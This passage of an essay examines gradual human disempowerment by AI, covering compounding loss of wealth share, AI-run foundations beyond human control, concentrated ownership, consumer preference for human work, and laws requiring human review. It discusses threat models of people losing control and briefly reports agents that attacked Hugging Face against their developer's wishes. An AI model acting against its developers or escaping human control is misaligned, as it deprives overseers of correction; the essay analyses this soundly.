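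Owners would control the machines that advise them, and most would presumably refuse advice that led to their own ruin. They could also ask a rival's AI for a second opinion. These safeguards work better against an obvious catastrophe than against a slow change in owners' tastes, which they may not want to resist by the time anyone points it out.

### A loss of 1 per cent a year

None of these replies has people losing everything at once, so it matters how fast they would lose ground. If human owners lose a fraction x of their share of the world's wealth each year, their share after t years is

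(1 − x)^t.

| Share lost each year | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years | Left after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 95 per cent | 90 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 61 per cent | 37 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 8 per cent | 0.6 per cent | Under 0.01 per cent |

People would lose their majority after 69 years at 1 per cent, and after nearly 700 years at 0.1 per cent. A difference too small for most investors to notice would therefore determine whether people still owned most of the economy in the 22nd century.

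People can grow richer even as their share of wealth falls. If the economy grew by 5 per cent a year, it would be about 130 times as large after a century, and people who held 37 per cent of it would be about 48 times as rich in total as at the start. They might suffer relative disempowerment without coming anywhere near absolute disempowerment, which would require the price of necessities to rise faster than their income.

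People's share of wealth falls when the wealth they don't own grows faster than the wealth they do, so some wealth must first leave human ownership. At present, people own nearly everything, directly or through companies, governments and charities, and an AI system can't hold property in its own name. But some property already has no human owner in the ordinary sense. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and has no shareholders, though the people on its board decide what it does. If an AI ran a similar foundation under rules that nobody could amend, the foundation's wealth would be beyond human control, and any gains it reinvested would add to that wealth.

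People could gradually lose their wealth through bequests to foundations of this kind, fees that advisers quietly collect, or laws that let AI systems own companies. To prevent this, a government could require every company to be ultimately owned by humans and limit what ownerless bodies may hold. It could also give every citizen a fund, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the income. Norway's government follows a similar guideline with its oil fund, aiming to withdraw only about 3 per cent a year. But a government could also abolish such funds, and an occupying army or a desperate parliament could seize the wealth far faster than people would lose it through bequests, fees or ownership laws.

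The rate of loss could also change over time. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent a year but falls by a twentieth each year, because people use AI to find and fix the faults in other AI. The total loss is then limited, and people permanently keep about 82 per cent of the original share. If the rate rises instead, because owners with a smaller share have less influence over the rules, the decline accelerates. A reasonably trustworthy AI would help make the next one more trustworthy, which makes a falling rate more likely, but it would not help with faults that neither people nor their AI systems could detect.

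### Everyone, or everyone but a few

"People own the machines" could describe a world where everyone owns a similar amount or one where a thousand families own them all. Ownership today is much closer to the second. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the shares and mutual funds that households hold, while the poorest half own about 1 per cent.

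Suppose machines did all the work in the United States and the national income of about 30 trillion dollars went to households in proportion to those holdings. The poorest half, about 66 million households, would share 300 billion dollars, or roughly 4,500 dollars each. An economy ten times as large would raise that to 45,000 dollars if prices and shares stayed the same. Growth could therefore make poor households comfortable, but they would still receive 1 per cent of the income and presumably have a similarly small share of influence.

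Owning shares in a company often gives people no control over it. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13 per cent of Meta's shares but roughly 61 per cent of the votes, because some of his shares carry ten votes each. The other shareholders can sell their shares or complain, but they can't outvote him. Most people who invest through index funds leave their votes to the fund managers, and few of these investors seem to mind getting the proceeds without making the decisions.

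The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against all people losing control than against most people losing it. If AI systems do what their owners want, a few owners and officials would have money, capable advisers and strong reasons to protect themselves, so it would take a long run of bad luck or bad judgement for all of them to lose control. Everyone else could lose control without any such run, because people without capital would lose their wages and officials would no longer need their work.

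Duvenaud argues that if everyone lived on payments from a fixed budget, people would also turn against one another, because more money for one person would mean less for everyone else. He accepts that they might instead persuade the government to increase the budget. But a few wealthy owners could benefit from this competition, since people competing for payments are less likely to ask who sets the budget.

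The replies about property and unequal ownership thus mainly support the case for power concentration. The replies about advisers and changing preferences better support the case for everyone losing control, because billionaires also listen to AI systems, and a fault in every model would affect its richest users too. Scarcity could produce either outcome. It would ruin people without land first, and would reach the largest owners only if they had also lost the protection of the state.

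Institutions that no human controls are the hardest case to judge. A state that ignored even its own leaders would disempower everyone, but this could happen only if the leaders overlooked it or couldn't agree on a remedy. Since there are few of them, they may be able to coordinate. If every AI did what its owner wanted, concentration of power would be much more likely than everyone losing control. But that condition is hard to meet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 weren't doing what OpenAI wanted, and they were far less capable than the systems this objection concerns.

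### Whether people should want to decide

Some defenders of ownership go further and question whether it would be bad for people to stop making the decisions. They argue that if an AI wants what people want and is wiser and less selfish than they are, it may be a mistake not to hand decisions over to it. Nobody would let a ten-year-old decide whether to go to war, and compared with such an AI, adults might be like that child.

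There is a strong case for handing functions to machines when that gives better results. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If AI drivers had a tenth as many fatal crashes, keeping human drivers everywhere for the sake of control would mean more than a million extra deaths a year. The same reasoning would apply to a health ministry or a court. Once the software is good enough, human review can make results worse, so requiring it can also harm people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a machine's mistake.

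Democracies already hand over decisions to get more of what voters value. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates, which politicians used to adjust before elections. The government still sets the inflation target, and Parliament can take back the power to set rates. Voters kept control of the goal because they could still see whether the Bank had met it.

Others want to decide for themselves even if the results are worse. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935, said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. Many people feel the same about their own lives and would resent even a happy marriage if a perfect matchmaker had arranged it. To them, a future that an AI has chosen for humanity lacks something, however pleasant.

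People also have a reason besides pride to keep making decisions themselves. They often discover what they value by making choices and living with them, so they may have no settled wishes for an AI to consult. A person who has never had to choose between a career and caring for a parent can't simply report which matters more. If machines made all such choices, people might lose the experience they need to tell a machine it was wrong.

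Duvenaud argued that people should keep control because it keeps their options open. They could still hand the future over to AI if they decided, after long reflection, that this was best. But if they lost control first, it would be a strange coincidence if competition produced a future they would have chosen. Wiblin objected that some things might be good whatever people think of them, and that the preferences of conscious machines might also count. On that view, a future without human control could be good. Duvenaud replied that this was possible but very unlikely, since something has probably gone badly wrong if people have died out.

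Much of Duvenaud's pessimism depends on this judgement about value. He puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, where doom means the destruction of almost everything he values, whether or not people are still alive. If he thought unrestricted competition between intelligent beings was good in itself, he would lower the figure to perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. His remaining worry would be that a stable ruler might impose the wrong values on everyone. Someone could therefore agree with him about where events are heading but disagree about whether to stop them.

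The two views conflict less when people can reverse a decision. Someone who cares about results can let an AI time a city's traffic lights, and someone who cares about self-government loses little by agreeing, because the city can switch to a different system next year. If the transfer is permanent, even someone who cares only about results needs evidence that the AI will stay aligned with what people want. The AI's own assurance isn't enough, even if the AI is perfectly aligned. Until people have better ways to check, anyone who cares about results has reason to keep the power to reverse the handover, at least for decisions where a mistake would be permanent.

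## What people may decline to hand over

Some functions could stay with people even after machines can do them better. Customers may want a person to do the work, the law may require one, or organisations may take decades to change. All three reasons already keep people in some jobs. Whether they answer the argument that important functions will be handed over depends on how long they last and which jobs they cover.

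### What a human label is worth

Researchers test how much people care who made something by showing them the same work under different labels. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans did this with creative writing in 16 experiments on 27,491 people, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Participants rated a text lower if they believed AI had written it or helped write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic. Ratings fell by 6.2 per cent on average, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

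Alwin de Rooij pooled experiments on paintings and other images in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025). Labelling a work as AI-made slightly reduced how much people liked it, and reduced how much meaning they saw in it more. Younger people minded the label less. Dolan's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (2026) quotes de Rooij's view that the resistance may be temporary, as it was with photography.

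Labels also matter when people want comfort. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues had AI reply to people who described an emotional experience. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive if they thought a human had written them. But a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer advice from AI when it seems more capable than a human and the answer doesn't have to be personal, as with a sales forecast.

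*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) gives the broadest estimate, combining 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, consumers responded less favourably to AI than to the alternative, by 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, about 58% of responses to the alternative would be more favourable than the average response to AI. The gap was smaller in more realistic experiments and had almost disappeared in the most recent ones.

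Participants spend no money when they give a low rating or promise to pay more. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Two experiments have tested such claims with real money, and neither found that people kept to them.

For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half of them knew that AI had written it, while the others thought it was by Jason Brown. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text to read it. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but it changed the average offer by only 0.2 cents and the typing time by 0.04 minutes. About 37 per cent said they would pay more for human writing. In this group,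 those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, yet offered about the same amount for the ending.

These participants were already halfway through a story and may have wanted to know how it ended. Someone who avoids AI fiction would never have started it. They also made their offers in private, so they could not impress anyone by supporting a human author.

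Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market in computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants redesigned games by telling an AI coding agent what to change, over three rounds. Another AI also redesigned games, by writing a single set of instructions for the same agent without testing the result. Players could pay up to a dollar to play a redesigned game instead of the original. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Professionals in creative industries did better than amateurs but still did worse than the AI, by 0.16 standard deviations.

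The AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human designers' games when players didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did, which was not a detectable difference. The human designers had expected their own games to win.

Each player spent only about a minute on a game by a stranger. AI wrote the code for every game, so the experiment tested whether people would pay for human ideas, not what they would pay for something made by hand. Conlon and Schwardmann think the results apply to ordinary creative jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books.

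A preference for human work also can't help human artists if buyers don't know which works are human-made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures were AI-generated. People were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-generated favourite, and many of them believed a person had made it.

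### When the person is part of the product

The experiments with money tested goods made by strangers. People may care much more about who provides a service if the provider is part of what they are buying. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector.

One way to recognise such goods is to ask whether the recipient would feel cheated on learning that a machine had provided them. A householder won't mind if a robot fixed a dripping tap, but a widow who learns that a program wrote and sent her friend's letter of condolence has lost most of what she valued in it, even if it was well written.

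Sport is the simplest case. A moped can beat any sprinter over 100 metres, but people still fill stadiums to watch sprinters, because they want to see what a human body can do. Live music is similar. A record 159 million people attended concerts by the promoter Live Nation in 2025, according to Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026). Audiences can also see that the performer is there, so they don't have to trust a label.

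A religion's rules may require a person to perform certain rites. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American religious group, launched an AI character called Father Justin, which told users it was a real priest and offered them absolution. After complaints, the group removed the character's title within days. Even if its answers about doctrine had been perfect, the absolution would have been invalid to a Catholic, because only an ordained man can give it.

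Friendship depends on choice, and a friend's visit is valuable partly because the friend could have spent the evening elsewhere. An AI companion makes no such choice, though many people evidently find its company good enough. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that such companions mostly serve people who had nobody to turn to, while clients of a therapist or similar professional are also paying for someone who has chosen to attend and is accountable. This distinction may be too neat, since a lonely person who is satisfied with an AI companion may stop looking for human company.

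Surveys suggest that people draw the line in roughly these places. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that participants accepted automating about 30 per cent of the occupations with current AI, and 58 per cent if AI became better and cheaper than people. Some objections were about performance and would disappear as AI improved, while others were about principle. Allwork.Space's *Americans support AI taking 30% of jobs according to new study* (2026) reports that resistance was strongest in jobs that involve trust, care and human meaning.

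Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 everyday tasks. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than anything to do with their health. Many were happy for AI to do most of a task as long as they kept the final say. But the questions were hypothetical, and the story experiment shows how little answers to such questions can predict.

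Some customers seem to act on a preference for human work. In a survey of small American businesses, 23 per cent said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, according to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026). The results don't show how many customers these businesses gained this way, or whether those customers paid more.

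### Spending when machine goods are nearly free

If machines make most things very cheaply, people might use the money they save to buy goods and services from one another. Whether they do depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how readily people switch from human goods to machine goods. If the elasticity is 2, people buy about 2 per cent more machine goods relative to human goods when the relative price of machine goods falls by 1 per cent.

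Suppose a household spends 50 dollars on human goods and 50 on machine goods, and machine goods then become 100 times cheaper. If the elasticity is 0.5, the household buys 10 times as many machine goods per human good as before. Each costs a hundredth as much, so the household spends a tenth as much on machine goods as on human goods. Out of every 100 dollars, about 9 go to machine goods and 91 to human goods. If the elasticity is 2, it buys 10,000 times as many machine goods per human good, and about 1 dollar in 100 goes to human goods.

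In general, if spending starts out equal, machine goods become k times cheaper and the elasticity is σ, the human share of spending is

1 / (1 + k^(σ − 1)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Human share if machine goods are 10 times cheaper | Human share if they are 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 0.8 | 61 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 1 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
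| 1.2 | 39 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 2 | 9 per cent | 1 per cent |

Small differences in the elasticity of substitution matter a great deal, and nobody knows what it will be. It presumably varies between pairs of goods. Cheap electricity is a poor replacement for a babysitter, so the elasticity between them is low. Two computer games are close substitutes, and the players in Conlon and Schwardmann's study didn't favour the one designed by a human.

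The formula also leaves out what people do as they get richer. Imas argues that people want some things partly because others can't have them, and that this desire never runs out. A portrait by a living painter is more exclusive than a file anyone can copy. Velikov's *What Will Be Scarce?* summarises the research behind this argument, in which rising incomes explain about three times as much of the movement between sectors as changing prices do. If that continues, the human share could be higher than the table suggests. The games experiment is weak evidence against Imas, because a one-minute game gives its player no status.

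Even a human share of 91 per cent would be weak evidence of who is in control. Farming accounts for about 1 per cent of American output, but everyone depends on it. People could spend 91 per cent of their money on concerts, carers and restaurants while machines produced their food and power, defended them and ran their administration for the remaining 9 per cent. The customers would also need an income. If most income went to the owners of computing, as in Restrepo's model, many people's jobs would consist of pleasing a small number of rich clients.

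### What the law reserves for people

Governments can require that a person be involved in a decision, whether or not customers want that. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, as a refused loan might. The right doesn't apply if a contract needs the automated decision, another law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. People who agreed, or whose contract needed the decision, can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

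Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, lending, policing and the courts as high-risk. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much, and override or stop it. The article doesn't require that person to make each decision.

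This duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and by two years, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California passed a narrower rule on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, the state's employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or fire someone, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). If they rely on it "primarily", a term the law doesn't define, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. The employer can't act on a result the reviewer can't corroborate, and must tell the employee that it used the software.

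The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Other laws he signed that autumn stop clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. They also stop lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

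The rule on firing protects people from a machine's decision, but it doesn't protect their jobs. A manager can consider the evidence carefully and still decide to replace a whole department with software. The rule also doesn't affect a company that never advertises the job. In the PYMNTS survey, small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid somebody off.

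### Whether a required reviewer still judges

Even when a law requires a human decision, the person may only sign off on the software's, because hurried reviewers tend to approve whatever it proposes. European courts have already had to decide how much human involvement is enough. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled in a case brought by several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud after software flagged them. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the review was little more than symbolic.

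In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on the score, even if the lender's employee formally makes the decision on the loan. The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid the law by adding an employee at the end of the process, but a court still has to work out how heavily the lender relied on the score.

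California's rule requires the reviewer to find support for the result, not just sign it. That should catch some plain mistakes, such as software confusing two employees with the same name. It will work less well on doubtful cases. Most personnel files contain something critical, so a manager who wants to agree with the software can probably find a reason.

Airline practice suggests what people need if they are to keep using their own judgement alongside a capable machine. A passenger jet first landed automatically in commercial service in 1965, yet rules still require two pilots in the cockpit. The pilots also practise emergencies in a simulator, usually about every six months, and have the authority to switch the autopilot off. Being on the plane gives them an unusually strong reason to pay attention. A loan officer or personnel manager seldom gets such practice and doesn't suffer when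 a decision goes wrong.

Inspectors could at least test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A labour inspector could plant a few files in which the software recommends firing the wrong person, then count how many the manager rejects. The two EU laws and California's do not require such a test.

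Legal protection for human reviewers can also outlast its usefulness, if the software improves until reviewers spoil more decisions than they correct. A society might still want a person to answer for the result. It would then be accepting worse decisions in exchange for accountability, and voters may eventually question that trade. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* describes such work as having a floor maintained by law rather than economics, so parliaments can also remove it.

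### AI as normal technology

Many organisations will keep people in place because they change slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a broader case against dramatic forecasts on this slowness in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate species or a superintelligence. They use "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its future and to recommend how to treat it.

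Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, building products on them, and adopting those products. Inventions can arrive every few months while adoption takes decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, has to test a product, train staff, rewrite procedures and settle who is liable. Meanwhile, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into work that is largely specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

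They also doubt that AI will greatly surpass trained people at everything that matters. They predicted, for example, that it would not be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten champion debaters at changing opinions. That isn't quite the same task, but it comes closer than they probably expected.

Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is already unlike earlier technologies. Employees, for example, can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to adopt one. Even in medicine, where adoption should be slow, the share of doctors using AI in their practice rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 66 per cent in 2024, according to American Medical Association surveys. They often used it for notes and other paperwork. *AI is not normal technology*, a later reply, suggests that the essay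 both pieces answer is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor express surprise that disappointment with GPT-5 had won people over, because a single product update is weak evidence about their thesis. By the same reasoning, the high scores of later models do little to refute it. The thesis is mostly about adoption, so the way to test it is to look at how people adopt AI.

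### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In November 2025 the employment-weighted share using it "in producing goods and services" was about 11 per cent, down one percentage point, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. The Bureau has since asked about AI use in any business function, which gives higher figures. The share of firms reporting such use rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Because the questions differ, the 11 and 22 per cent figures don't show that use has doubled.

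Other surveys give much higher numbers for AI use, but they also show that relying on AI is still unusual. Klement's *High hopes* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of some 6,000 executives in four rich countries said their firm used AI. But average use was only 1.5 hours a week, and the executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3 per cent in three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that, of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86 per cent used AI and 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

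Some of the delay comes from people's reluctance to be seen relying on AI. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less often when the person evaluating them could see them doing so, and their work was worse as a result. This reluctance will probably fade once everyone assumes that colleagues use AI.

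These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present fairly well. A crude projection from two numbers gives some idea of how long the delay might last. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing at the rate this implies, half of firms will use it by about the end of 2029 and nine tenths by about 2035. This counts any use, however trivial, and firms would take longer to hand over whole decisions.

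Factories were also slow to adopt electricity. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by about 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came after they had rebuilt their factories around small motors on each machine. Electricity eventually replaced steam, so a factory owner in 1900 would have been wrong to take the slow start as a sign that steam would survive.

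Slow adoption therefore only delays a handover, unless something else stops adoption partway, such as a law, a lasting preference for people or a lasting weakness in the machines. The delay is still worth having because it gives people more time to reverse a handover or organise against it. But it may be shorter than the habits of existing firms suggest, because slow firms can lose business to new ones that never had a human procedure to replace.

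### Which functions stay, and whether they steer

People's preference for humans mainly protects work in which people meet or admire one another, such as nursing, therapy, worship, sport and live performance. Some of this work shapes society, since carers and clergy pass on values to the people they look after, but most of it doesn't involve setting budgets, directing research or commanding armies. *Not all AI is created equal* found that people object less to AI in business and management than in transport and public safety, so the preference seems weakest in the offices where many large decisions are made.

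Politics could be an exception. Voters may want human leaders for the same reason that Wheeler and colleagues' participants wanted the final say, and constitutions generally reserve high offices for people. However, reserving an office for a person does less to stop that person from handing their judgement over to a machine.

The laws in Europe and California mostly cover decisions about one person at a time, such as a loan, a dismissal or a diagnosis. Court judgements matter more than the other decisions, because one case can change the rules for everyone. But none of these laws stops a company from letting software decide where to invest, or a ministry from letting it draft the budget, though these choices affect millions of people.

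Slow adoption protects a wider range of functions, including those of hospitals, utilities and government departments, but only temporarily and unevenly. Software companies are handing over work much faster than hospitals are. AI developers are among the fastest, even though their research determines what every other organisation will later be able to delegate.
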